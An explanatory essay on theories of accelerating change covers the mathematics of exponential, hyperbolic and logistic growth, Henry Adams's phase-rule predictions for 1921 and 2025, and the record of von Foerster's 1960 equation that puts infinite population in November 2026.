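# Theories of accelerating change: their predictions, their record and their statistics

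## What the theories claim and how growth curves behave

Theories of accelerating change claim that history speeds up over the long run, in population, technology, economic output or knowledge, until the old pattern has to end. Writers have proposed such theories since about 1900. The pattern may end in an explosion, a slowdown or a move to a new regime. The date when it ends is the theory's transition date, and several authors have calculated one to the year.

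Two of those dates have just passed. The American historian Henry Adams, in a January 1909 essay included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, calculated that the last phase of human thought would end in 1921, or in about 2025 if an earlier phase had lasted a century longer than he supposed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity late in 2026, and the paper's full title gave the date as Friday, 13 November. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reported that by that day world population had passed 8 billion and there was concern in many countries about too few births.

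### Three separate claims

Predictions of accelerating change usually combine three claims: that change is speeding up, that the acceleration converges on a date, and that a known mechanism drives it. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

"Speeding up" can mean two things. In exponential growth, the amount added rises each year but the percentage rate stays the same, as in a savings account at 5% interest. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate also rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Evidence for exponential growth is common, but it is not evidence for superexponential growth.

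Growth can keep accelerating in percentage terms without reaching infinity at a finite date. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg's review of the mathematical models, gives two equations that show the difference. In both, a quantity X starts at 1 and its percentage growth rate rises as X gets larger. If the rate is 1 + log X, the solution is exp(eᵗ − 1), which is finite at every moment. If the rate is 1 + (log X)², the solution is exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. At t = 1 the first curve is ahead, at 5.6 against 4.7, but at t = 1.5 the values are about 33 and 1.3 million. An observer at t = 1 with slightly noisy data could establish that growth was accelerating but not whether X would become infinite at a finite date.

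Steady growth can also produce a definite date. Sandberg describes a simple case in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. Machines overtake humans at a definite time, which may seem sudden to people who paid little attention to machines that were far below human level.

Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster. They added that their equation served as "an adequate empirical formula" even without this reasoning, so a reader can accept the fit and reject the explanation. But a curve with no mechanism behind it gives no reason to expect the next century to resemble the last, and doesn't show what might break the pattern.

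### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

An exponential curve follows the formula N(t) = N₀eʳᵗ, where N₀ is the starting amount and r is the constant growth rate. Its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. At 2% a year, N doubles about every 35 years, whether it is a thousand or a billion. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that no moment on such a curve differs in kind from any other. To predict a year from an exponential curve, a forecaster must therefore use a threshold from another source, such as an estimate of the computing power of a human brain.

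Hyperbolic growth has its date built in. It arises when the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity itself, so that dN/dt = N²/K, and its formula is

N(t) = K/(t* − t).

Here t* is the date at which the curve goes to infinity and K is a constant that sets the scale. The growth rate is 1/(t* − t), or one divided by the time left. Each doubling of the quantity takes half of the time left when it begins.

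The logistic curve, or S-curve, has a ceiling C:

N(t) = C/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

The logistic curve solves the equation dN/dt = rN(1 − N/C). While the quantity N is far below the ceiling C, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential, so an early S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential. As N approaches C, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. N grows by the largest amount per year at the midpoint m, the inflection point, when it reaches half of C.

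Yakovenko relates the three curves by adding a term in N² to the exponential equation, in which dN/dt is proportional to N. A negative term represents crowding and gives the logistic curve. A positive term represents members of the population helping one another and gives a curve that starts out exponential, turns hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster and colleagues drew the same contrast between competition and cooperation. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes compete for space and food, and their numbers follow the logistic curve, but humans, they suggested, had been cooperating for two thousand years.

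Hyperbolic, exponential and logistic curves can pass through the same two points and then diverge. The hyperbola 100/(100 − t), the exponential 2^(t/50) and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4 all equal 1 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 50.

| Time t | Hyperbola | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.54 |
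| 87.5 | 8 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| 100 | infinite | 4 | 3 |

The hyperbola's successive doublings take 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 units of time and so on, and although there are infinitely many, they add up to exactly 100. The curve therefore reaches infinity at a finite time, t*, which is called a finite-time singularity, and no real quantity can follow it all the way. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated the doubling times that the 1960 equation required for population. They were about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months, less than the length of a pregnancy, by the end of 2025.

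In the first half of the table, up to t = 50, the hyperbola and the exponential differ by at most about 6%. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted their curve to population estimates that scattered around it by roughly 7%. Such data are too scattered to distinguish the two kinds of growth over a single doubling, so a claim of hyperbolic growth needs a record that spans several doublings.

Hyperbolic growth is one case of a more general equation, which Sandberg writes as dX/dt = gXᵠ, with g a constant. If the exponent φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives the hyperbola. The date depends heavily on φ, so knowing only that φ exceeds 1 is not enough to predict it. If X starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year, it becomes infinite after 100 years with φ = 2 and after 1,000 years with φ = 1.1.

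### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

People who look for these patterns usually choose axes on which the expected curve becomes a straight line, because the eye judges straight lines well. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 8 have the same length. An exponential is straight when the quantity is on a logarithmic scale and time is on an ordinary one. For a hyperbola both scales have to be logarithmic, and the horizontal axis has to show the time left instead of the calendar year. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

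log N = log K − log(t* − t),

which is a line with a slope of −1. In the example, the time left goes 100, 50, 25, 12.5 while the quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8. Each step is a halving on one axis and a doubling on the other. If the formula is K/(t* − t)ᵏ, the slope is −k. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated k at 0.990, give or take 0.009, which is as good as 1.

Drawing this plot requires choosing t* first, because every horizontal position depends on it. Changing the date from 2026 to 2040 hardly shifts the point for the year 1000, which goes from 1,026 years left to 1,040, but it shifts the point for 1958 by about a fifth, from 68 to 82. A change in the fitted slope then offsets much of the difference. Yakovenko cites a study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. If the exponent is allowed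 to vary, the data only weakly constrain the date. A straight line on such axes is weak evidence for other reasons too, especially when the points are hand-picked events.

Yakovenko recommends a simpler plot, common in physics. For a hyperbola, 1/N equals (t* − t)/K, so a graph of 1/N against calendar time is a straight line that falls to zero at t*. In the example, 1/N is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at times 0, 50, 75 and 87.5. The date t* can be read off the graph, so it doesn't have to be chosen beforehand. Departures from a hyperbola are also visible early. On Yakovenko's plot, the world population data lie close to a straight line from about 1800 to 2000 and then bend away from it.

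### What "singularity" has meant

The term "singularity" for the end point of accelerating change entered this subject through *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by one mathematician on another. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept progressing faster. The trend seemed to lead to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave no date for the conversation. He also did not put the phrase in quotation marks, so the wording may be his or von Neumann's.

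The hyperbola K/(t* − t) has what mathematicians call a pole at t*, not an essential singularity. Near a pole a function grows in size without limit, while near an essential singularity it varies wildly and comes as close as one likes to every possible value. If Ulam meant the term strictly, it suits a breakdown of prediction better than a run to infinity, though that may be reading too much into one sentence of a memoir. Ulam did describe von Neumann's own forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. By Ulam's account, the forecasting worked very well for the political events that led to the Second World War and badly afterwards, when von Neumann expected another calamity almost at once.

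Later writers have used "singularity" in several incompatible ways. Sandberg counted nine, of which four matter most here. The first is the point where an equation's value becomes infinite, which hardly anyone expects to happen in the real world. The second, associated with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is a horizon beyond which people cannot predict, because change becomes too fast or minds much greater than ours appear. The third is the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines able to design better machines leave human intelligence far behind. The fourth, used by the forecaster Theodore Modis among others, is the inflection point of a giant S-shaped curve of change, after which change slows down.

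The last of these meanings is close to the reverse of the first, and many writers, including Vinge, have switched between meanings. Sandberg thinks the confusion has misled critics as well. Some have dismissed the whole idea because infinities are unphysical, but that objection rules out only the literal sense. The intended meaning also affects what counts as evidence. Long series of historical data can help show whether growth has been superexponential, but Sandberg doubts that they can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to continue an existing trend.

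### How to score a prediction

The tests for every case are whether the author stated a date or a quantity in advance, whether later data matched the prediction, and whether a rival curve would have fit the data as well.

Adams stated a date but no measurable quantity; he assigned numbers to his phases of thought without a unit. The 1960 equation is far easier to check because it gives a population for every year up to the singularity. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) objects to such checking. Rocha argues that the 1960 authors were writing tongue in cheek and expected society to bring its numbers under control before the date. Their subtitle was indeed conditional: population would approach infinity if it went on growing as it had. This is a fair defence of what they believed, but the equation's figures for the years after 1960 can still be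 compared with the counts.

That comparison is an out-of-sample test, meaning that it uses data that played no part in the fit. It is much harder to pass than a comparison with the original data, because a curve with adjustable constants will follow most smooth series reasonably well. It can also show when the projections began to fail. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections stayed relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993, about halfway to the predicted date.

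Some theorists would not count it as a failure if growth did not become infinite on the predicted date. Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, regard a singularity in a fitted curve as a sign of a coming change of regime, and Sandberg compares it to the infinities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of the theory. This interpretation is reasonable, but some large change is under way in most decades, so almost any outcome would fit the prediction unless the author said beforehand which change to expect and how close to the predicted date.

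Authors skip comparison with rival curves more often than any other test. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the 1960 equation, includes a suggestion to change the date to about 2100 and the exponent to 1.17. The curve still matches the population data reasonably well, though the date has moved by more than seventy years. Exponentials and S-curves are rivals with different formulas, and a fair comparison must account for the number of adjustable constants. The exponential and the simple hyperbola each have two, while the logistic and the hyperbola with a free exponent each have three. The extra constant allows a closer fit whether or not the curve is right.

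Sandberg also warns that people who list great events remember recent ones more easily, and that people inclined to believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try models that have one. A published fit may therefore be the only curve its author tried.

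## Henry Adams's phases of history, 1904 to 1909

Henry Adams spent much of his later life looking for a law of history as definite as the laws of mechanics. He tried twice to show that history was accelerating toward a break. In 1904 he based his argument on the growth of coal power. In 1909 he divided the history of human thought into phases and calculated when the last one would end.

### Coal power, doubling every ten years

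Adams (1918) made the coal argument in "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams* that he dated 1904. He wrote that the nineteenth century had agreed to measure its progress by coal output. He said world output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, measured by the power people got from coal rather than by tonnage, because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings make a 64-fold rise in power, so his figures imply that tonnage rose only 16 to 21 times and doubled about every 14 or 15 years.

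A quantity that doubles every ten years grows exponentially, and exponential growth does not imply an end date. To show that history as a whole was speeding up, Adams needed slower doubling in earlier centuries, but he had no figures for them. He proposed a doubling time of 50 years, or perhaps 25, for the eighteenth century, said the exact period mattered little, and applied one uniform rate back to 1400 to save trouble. He also suggested that the "attraction" of each century, meaning the pull of new forces on the human mind, was the square of the previous century's, and conceded that any other formula would do as well. Growth was very probably slower before 1800, but Adams's estimate of how much slower was an assumption.

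Adams's end point was the limit of the mind's capacity. He wrote that the average mind could no longer follow science in 1900, and that if science went on doubling or quadrupling its complexities every ten years, even mathematics would soon fail. Another generation at that pace, he argued, would require a new kind of social mind. He added that the mind had always reacted successfully before and nothing proved that it would now fail, "but it would need to jump." Nobody can measure how close a society is to such a limit.

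In the next chapter, on 1905, Adams wrote that if his theory came near to measuring real motion it "would verify or disprove itself within thirty years", which allows a check in the mid-1930s. World coal output was roughly 1.3 billion tonnes in 1913 and no higher in 1934. If the power obtained from coal had doubled every ten years, it would have more than quadrupled over that period. With output flat, each tonne would have had to yield over four times as much power, a bigger gain than Adams reported for the sixty years before 1900. Power stations improved greatly, but most coal went to furnaces, locomotives and household grates, which improved much less.

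By then oil had replaced coal for some uses. Helen Thompson argued in Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?* that Adams overlooked this change, although navies were already moving to oil in his last years. Including oil would not bring growth up to his rate, since in 1934 it still supplied far less energy than coal. Over a longer period his rate was even further off. Coal output rose about sevenfold between 1913 and 2023, to some 9 billion tonnes, while the eleven doublings his rate implied would have multiplied it by about 2,000.

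### The square-root calculation

Adams dated "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" 1 January 1909. In this essay, the last in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he replaced coal with an analogy from chemistry. Ice, water and steam are three phases of one substance, which passes abruptly from one to the next at a critical point that depends on temperature and pressure. Adams treated human thought as a substance of the same kind. He substituted attraction for pressure and acceleration for temperature, and kept volume. Thought would change its form when the three reached critical values.

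Adams needed one change of phase that nobody disputed, and he chose the turn from religious to scientific thought between 1500 and 1700, which the Church acknowledged when it condemned Galileo in 1633. He called everything earlier the Religious Phase, and the years from 1600 to 1900 the Mechanical Phase, when people pictured the universe as a machine. An Electric Phase followed, and then an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time thought filled space. He explained that thought in terms of ether meant thought in terms of itself, or pure mathematics and metaphysics.

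Adams first tried to use gravity to find how long each phase lasted. He drew the path of thought beside that of the comet of 1843, which fell toward the sun for centuries, swung round it in a few hours and flew back out. But the comet sped up too slowly to match his estimate that society commanded a thousand times more power in 1900 than in 1800, or about ten doublings in a century. He therefore turned to what he called the usual electric law of squares, which he took to mean that the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. In the invented series 6, 36, 1,296, the last number stands for the Mechanical Phase. The next value is 1,679,616, which Adams called equivalent to a straight line to infinity.

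He then applied the same rule in reverse to time, so that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. Since the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, the Religious Phase must have lasted 300², or 90,000. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which Adams rounded to seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase, at a little over four years, would then take thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase instead ran to 2000, and so lasted 400 years, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half, and the end would fall in about 2025.

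Adams described two possible sequels. Thought might subside into mere consciousness, with an indefinitely long stationary period like the one the economist John Stuart Mill had foreseen. Or people might master the forces of the molecule, the atom and the electron and gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water to vapour. He did not choose between them, and since his theory allowed for both stagnation and limitless power, events after 1921 could hardly have counted against it.

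Neither of the scientific laws Adams borrowed supports his use of the square root, because neither involves lengths of time. The phase rule of the American physicist Willard Gibbs relates the number of phases that can exist together to the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary freely. The law of squares in electricity describes how the force between two charges weakens with the square of the distance between them.

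### How the dates depend on Adams's choices

The square root of 300 years is 17.3 years only because Adams counted in years. The same 300 years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years. Every unit gives a different history:

| Unit of time | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
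| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Months | 1,080,000 years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Days | 33 million years | 331 days | 18 days | December 1900 |

If Adams had counted in months instead of years, his square-root rule would have put the limit of thought more than three years before he wrote. The date depends on the unit because the rule takes the square root of the number alone. A rule that makes each interval a fixed fraction of the last, as in some forecasts of AI progress, gives the same date in any unit.

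Adams could compare his 90,000-year Religious Phase with one outside figure. He noted that few anthropologists would allow less than 100,000 years since humans passed from instinct to thought, which is fairly close. But the Religious Phases in the table range from 900 years to 33 million, depending on the unit of time, and Adams had no reason except habit to work in years.

Adams's square-root rule can be continued forever. After 17.3 and 4.2 years, further square roots give 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. The phases shrink toward one year but never get shorter than that, so their total length grows without limit, unlike that of a hyperbola's doublings. Adams reached a final phase because he stopped listing phases. Earlier in the same essay he had ranked the states of matter and energy from solids up to ether, with space and "hyper-space" above it. Adding phases for those two would have moved the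 end from 1921 to about 1925.

His choice of when the Mechanical Phase ended matters far more. On his rule the end of thought comes about twenty years after that date, whatever the date is:

| Mechanical Phase, from 1600 to | Electric and Ethereal Phases together | End |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 20.5 years | 1890 |
| 1900 | 21.5 years | 1921 |
| 1950 | 23 years | 1973 |
| 2000 | 24.5 years | 2025 |

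Adams himself raised the possibility that the Mechanical Phase ended in 1870, when the dynamo, which generates electric current, was coming into use. In that case, thought had reached its limit nineteen years before he wrote. He called the effect of extending the phase by fifty or a hundred years "trifling". He was right about the length of the later phases, since an extra century adds only three years to them. But ending the Mechanical Phase a century later delays the date when thought reaches its limit by 103 years, while starting it in 1500 instead of 1600 delays that date by three years.

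The whole prediction therefore depends on when people stopped thinking mechanically, and no observation settles that date. Anyone who wanted the theory to predict the present could date that change to about two decades ago.

### Whether Adams meant it, and what historians have made of it

Adams introduced his calculation as a guess at what a trained physicist might one day do, "merely for the amusement of guessing". If the arrangement failed to fit the facts, he wrote, the physicist should try another. He never published the essay. His brother Brooks published it in 1919, a year after Henry's death, and blamed illness for the delay. Brooks called Henry "intensely serious" about his philosophy, but he was defending a side of Henry that he thought the memoir had slighted. He admitted that Henry loved paradox, and that he was never quite sure how much Henry believed his own paradoxes.

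Letters from 1900 suggest that Adams expected a break in history before he had a formula for it. In one, quoted in Burich's *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis* (1991), he reckoned that history had changed course every thirty years, in 1830, 1860 and 1890, and that the next term was "not 1920, but infinity." In another, quoted in Hatch's *History, Science, and Metaphor*, he predicted that the period from 1900 to 1930 would "break its damned neck long before it gets through" if it kept up its speed. He seems to have been serious about the coming break but fairly casual about the arithmetic, which he kept changing while the end stayed within about thirty years.

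The historian Roy F. Nichols took the phases literally and assessed them before the American Historical Association in December 1934, as Adams's thirty years were running out (The New England Quarterly, 1935). He agreed that new forces affect thought and that the great forces had come in roughly Adams's order, but he rejected any calculable law. The thought of the previous thirty years, centred on Einstein's work, showed no sign of exhaustion. Yet Nichols also noted that physicists could by then describe the universe only in mathematical symbols, which he identified with Adams's final phase. This is the closest thing to a success in the record, but the match is vague. Physicists had become more mathematical, but they had also largely abandoned the ether, and they produced quantum mechanics a few years after thought was due to reach its limit.

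Campbell, in *Academic Criticism on Henry Adams*, reports that the literary critic Yvor Winters found a "childish mentality" in everything Adams wrote except his history of the Jefferson and Madison administrations. Campbell replies that Adams carefully followed the best science of his day. That is a fair defence of Adams's pessimism about energy, which many physicists shared, but no science of the day supported taking the square root of a number of years. Steinhart (2011), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, paraphrased Adams's essay because he found the original "almost completely unreadable".

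Hatch reads Adams's science as metaphor, a way of making readers feel that people had used reason to build machines that it could no longer explain. He thinks the dynamo, Adams's symbol for the new age, partly succeeds as metaphor, but that the phase essay fails because its scientific apparatus hides the metaphor. Thompson, more concerned with energy than with literary form, credits Adams with seeing that societies risk disaster when they use energy without understanding it. Her point holds even though all of Adams's dates were wrong, but it doesn't depend on his phases.

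Burich offers the most ambitious defence of Adams. He argues that Adams believed phases end in breaks, after which events no longer depend on what came before, and that Adams welcomed the freedom this gave. Most historians since William Jordy's 1952 study, he writes, have read Adams in nearly the opposite way, treating his science as the rigid determinism of a disappointed patrician. Burich's reading fits the letters of 1900 well, and it makes the essay an early statement of the idea that a singularity marks a change of regime. But it does not support the calculation, because if each phase breaks with the one before, the length of the Mechanical Phase gives no information about the length of the Electric Phase, and there is no basis for either 1921 or 2025.

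## The 1960 equation that put infinite population in November 2026

Henry Adams had no unit for what he measured, but the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster chose a quantity that people had been estimating for centuries, the world's population. He and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation for it in *Science* on 4 November 1960. According to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), newspapers and magazines around the world discussed the paper.

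### From a constant growth rate to a rising one

Von Foerster and colleagues began with births and deaths. If people have γ children per head each year and a fraction θ of them die, the population N changes by

dN/dt = aN, where a = γ − θ.

If a is constant, growth is exponential. The authors thought this would happen only in conditions close to paradise, with unlimited food and no harmful contact between individuals. For most species, biologists assume that a decreases as N rises, for instance as a₀ − a₁N, which gives the logistic curve.

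For humans, the authors let a rise with N instead. They put their argument about cooperation in the terms of game theory, in which a coalition turns many competing players into a single player whose only opponent is nature. The authors chose

a = a₀N^(1/k), which gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

and left the constants a₀ and k for the data to settle.

The easiest way to solve this equation is to follow the quantity N^(−1/k), which shrinks as the population grows. According to the equation, it falls by the same amount, a₀/k, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero at some date t*, and N^(−1/k) can be zero only if N is infinite. So N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t* − t), which rearranges to

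N = K/(t* − t)ᵏ, with K = (k/a₀)ᵏ.

A smaller a₀ weakens the feedback, which delays t* but does not remove it. With k equal to 1, a population growing at 2% a year would become infinite in 50 years.

### The fit to 24 estimates

The authors searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They checked that the estimates were independent and dropped any that seemed to copy another. In a note they added that they had left the year 1958 out of the calculations. They then used the method of least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible in total. It gave them

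- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

with a typical gap of about 7% between an estimate and the curve. With these constants, 1 billion people grow at 0.5% a year, 3 billion at 1.6% and 8.3 billion at 4.5%.

The decimal .87 corresponds to about 13 November, which is von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke and pointed to the ±5.5 years in the paper's fine print. The fitted range runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032, and von Foerster and his co-authors claimed in the text to know the date only to within about ten years.

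"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" appears to contain an error. Its formula implies that each doubling of the population takes 0.503 of the time left before the predicted date, or about 33 years from 1960, but the printed figure is 0.445, which gives the 30 years that Shendruk quotes.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot also ran the curve backwards. It gave about 200,000 people a million years ago and a population of one, the first human being, some 200 billion years ago. Astronomers then estimated that the universe was 24 billion years old. The three presented the calculation as fun and said that their assumption of communication loses its meaning in the remote past. They didn't apply the same caution to the near future, although the assumption could fail there too.

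### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

To show that the equation was reliable, the authors wrote that earlier rulers could have used it to predict the date from the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did not show how they calculated the errors they quoted for Elizabeth I and Napoleon, but they seem to have kept their own values of K and k and solved the equation for t* using one population estimate for each ruler's time. With 600 million people in 1600, this puts t* in 1916, 111 years too early. With 1 billion in 1804, it puts t* in 1993, 34 years too early. Both errors are close to the quoted ones. But they had calculated K and k from data that ran into the twentieth century, so neither ruler could have known them. If this is how they did it, the exercise is not an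 out-of-sample test.

Population data up to 1700 alone would have put the singularity more than a thousand years after 2026. The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used United Nations estimates in which population rose from about 300 million at the time of Christ to 600 million in 1600. On a hyperbola, a doubling that took 1,600 years puts the singularity another 1,600 years ahead, in about 3200. Yakovenko fitted a more flexible curve to the period from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and got 3130.

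The same UN estimate conflicts with the claim that one curve describes two millennia of population growth. The 1960 formula gives a population of about 95 million at the time of Christ, a third of the UN figure.

### The record after 1960

The formula gives a population for every year, so anyone can compare it with current UN estimates (in billions):

| Year | 1960 formula | UN estimate | Formula's error |
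|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | −8% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | −12% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.17 | +12% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | +55% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | +237% |

For three decades the real population was larger than the supposedly alarmist formula had predicted. This kept the argument going in *Science*, which printed two batches of letters in 1961 and the authors' reply in 1962, according to Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. The mathematician James Serrin returned to the subject in 1975 with "Is Doomsday on Target?", when the real population was about 12% ahead of the formula. Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" followed in 1987. Its title was correct, since the world reached 5 billion people that year and the formula gives 4.7 billion.

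The equation never persuaded demographers. They objected to its exotic prediction, its lack of a supporting model and its suspicious simplicity, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025). As more data appeared, other researchers reported exponents from 0.7 to 1.

Commentators disagree about when the equation failed. MacEachern, as quoted by Gibbs, dates the failure to around 1993. Willms, in the talk abstract *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still ahead of the equation in 1994. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues write that demographers could see the divergence from the late 1970s, and their own analysis found that the pattern changed about six decades ago. The dates differ mainly because some writers looked at the size of the population and others at its growth rate.

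The growth rate is the more sensitive measure. On a graph of 1/N against time, any two population figures are enough to draw the hyperbola's straight line and find where it reaches zero. If population really followed one hyperbola, every pair would give the same date. The years in which population reached each billion, as Johansen and Sornette list them, together with Yakovenko's figure of 8.06 billion for 2023, give these results:

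| Period | Population (billions) | Average growth per year | Date of infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804–1927 | 1 to 2 | 0.6% | 2050 |
| 1927–1960 | 2 to 3 | 1.2% | 2026 |
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 | 2.1% | 2016 |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 | 1.7% | 2039 |
| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 | 1.5% | 2059 |
| 1999–2023 | 6 to 8.06 | 1.2% | 2093 |

Population growth in the last interval before the paper gives exactly 2026 as the date of infinite population. In the 1960s the projected date moved closer, to 2016, and after that it moved away faster than the calendar advanced. Based on population growth from 1960 to 1974, 42 years remained at the end of that period, compared with 70 years based on growth from 1999 to 2023.

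The equation's rule that growth speeds up as population rises therefore broke down in the 1970s, although its population figures stayed close for another twenty years. The real population had run ahead of the formula, which caught up in about 1994, when it gave 5.64 billion and the actual figure was 5.66 billion. By then the formula was growing at 3% a year and the real population at about half that rate, so the match was temporary.

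### Why growth slowed

World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year between the mid-1960s and 1970, depending on the series. Death rates had fallen quickly after the Second World War as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improved, while birth rates stayed high. Then birth rates fell too, and Shendruk reports that the global rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

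The equation combines births and deaths into a single rate, a, and this hid a limit that demographers could have calculated in 1960. Growth cannot exceed the birth rate, even if nobody dies. The world then had about 36 births a year for every thousand people, or 3.6%. The formula gives faster growth than that from about 1999 onward. After that, even with no deaths, the birth rate would have had to rise above its 1960 level and keep rising ever faster.

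A larger and better connected population may well have produced the medicine and farming that let more children survive, as the authors supposed. But the population growth rate has more than halved since 1960, even though far more people can now communicate with one another. The benefits of cooperation did not have to lead to larger families.

Cohen had published a model in 1995 in which the feedback can weaken. It uses carrying capacity, the number of people that the Earth can support with the technology of the day. As Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues describe it, each additional person raises the carrying capacity by c people. Population grows exponentially if c is 1, along a logistic curve if c is less than 1, and along a runaway curve like that of 1960 if c is more than 1. Cohen allowed c to shrink as the population grew, so that growth could first accelerate and then slow down, whereas the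 1960 equation in effect assumes that c stays above 1 forever.

The economist Michael Kremer later based the feedback on ideas instead of births, with more people producing more technology. Some researchers have recently modeled whether AI could restore this feedback by doing the research.

### The "peoplo-stat"

The last part of the paper supports Rocha's defence that the authors did not expect the population to become infinite on that date. They proposed a mechanism to hold the population at whatever level people preferred, which they called a "peoplo-stat" by analogy with a thermostat. To keep a population constant, the birth rate must equal one divided by the average life span. The authors calculated that this meant cutting the 1960 birth rate by about half, to little more than two children per family, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult.

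This defence was available from the start. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that von Foerster did not really believe people would breed to infinity and was using the equation to get attention. It also reported that von Foerster, a father of three, suggested heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, connects it to von Foerster's main field, cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. In cybernetics, a forecast that only extends a system's past behaviour will fail if the system can adapt. Rocha complains that *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, Javier Birchenall's 2026 assessment in *Science*, covers the equation's successes and its final failure but overlooks the irony. MacEachern, too, told Gibbs he doubted that von Foerster and his co-authors believed in the date, and he credited their theatrical style for the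 paper still being remembered.

Birth rates have since fallen by about as much as the 1960 paper proposed. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer, so a lower birth rate is needed to balance deaths, and partly because earlier growth left the world with many young adults. No general "peoplo-stat" caused the decline. Some governments pressed for smaller families, most harshly in China, but birth rates also fell in countries where the government did not.

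This defence works better for the date than for the rest of the paper. Von Foerster and his co-authors also wrote, apparently without irony, that they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population growth for at least three more generations, and they used the curve's close fit as evidence. That prediction has held up so far. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, credits von Foerster with correctly assuming that ingenuity would keep most of the world fed, and puts the population at around 8.3 billion. The paper's prediction about food was more accurate than that of the 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*, which forecast mass famine.

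### What ±5.5 years measured

Even if the choice of day was a joke, the margin of ±5.5 years was calculated by a standard method. Least squares finds the constants that make a chosen curve fit the data best. The margin on each constant then shows how far it could move before the curve fitted noticeably worse, given the scatter of the points. So ±5.5 years is the precision with which these estimates locate t* if population follows K/(t* − t)ᵏ, apart from random scatter of about 7%. Readers easily mistake this margin for the uncertainty of the forecast, which also depends on whether population follows that curve.

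That is fitting error, whereas model error arises when the real process follows some other curve, or follows the chosen one for a while and then stops. The scatter around a curve reveals little about model error, since several curves can pass equally close to the same points. More estimates of past population would have reduced the fitting error but would not have shown that families were about to get smaller.

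Even with t* moved to the latest date in its margin of error, the middle of 2032, and the other constants unchanged, the equation gives about 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number. Refitting K to match the later date would increase K and raise the figure further.

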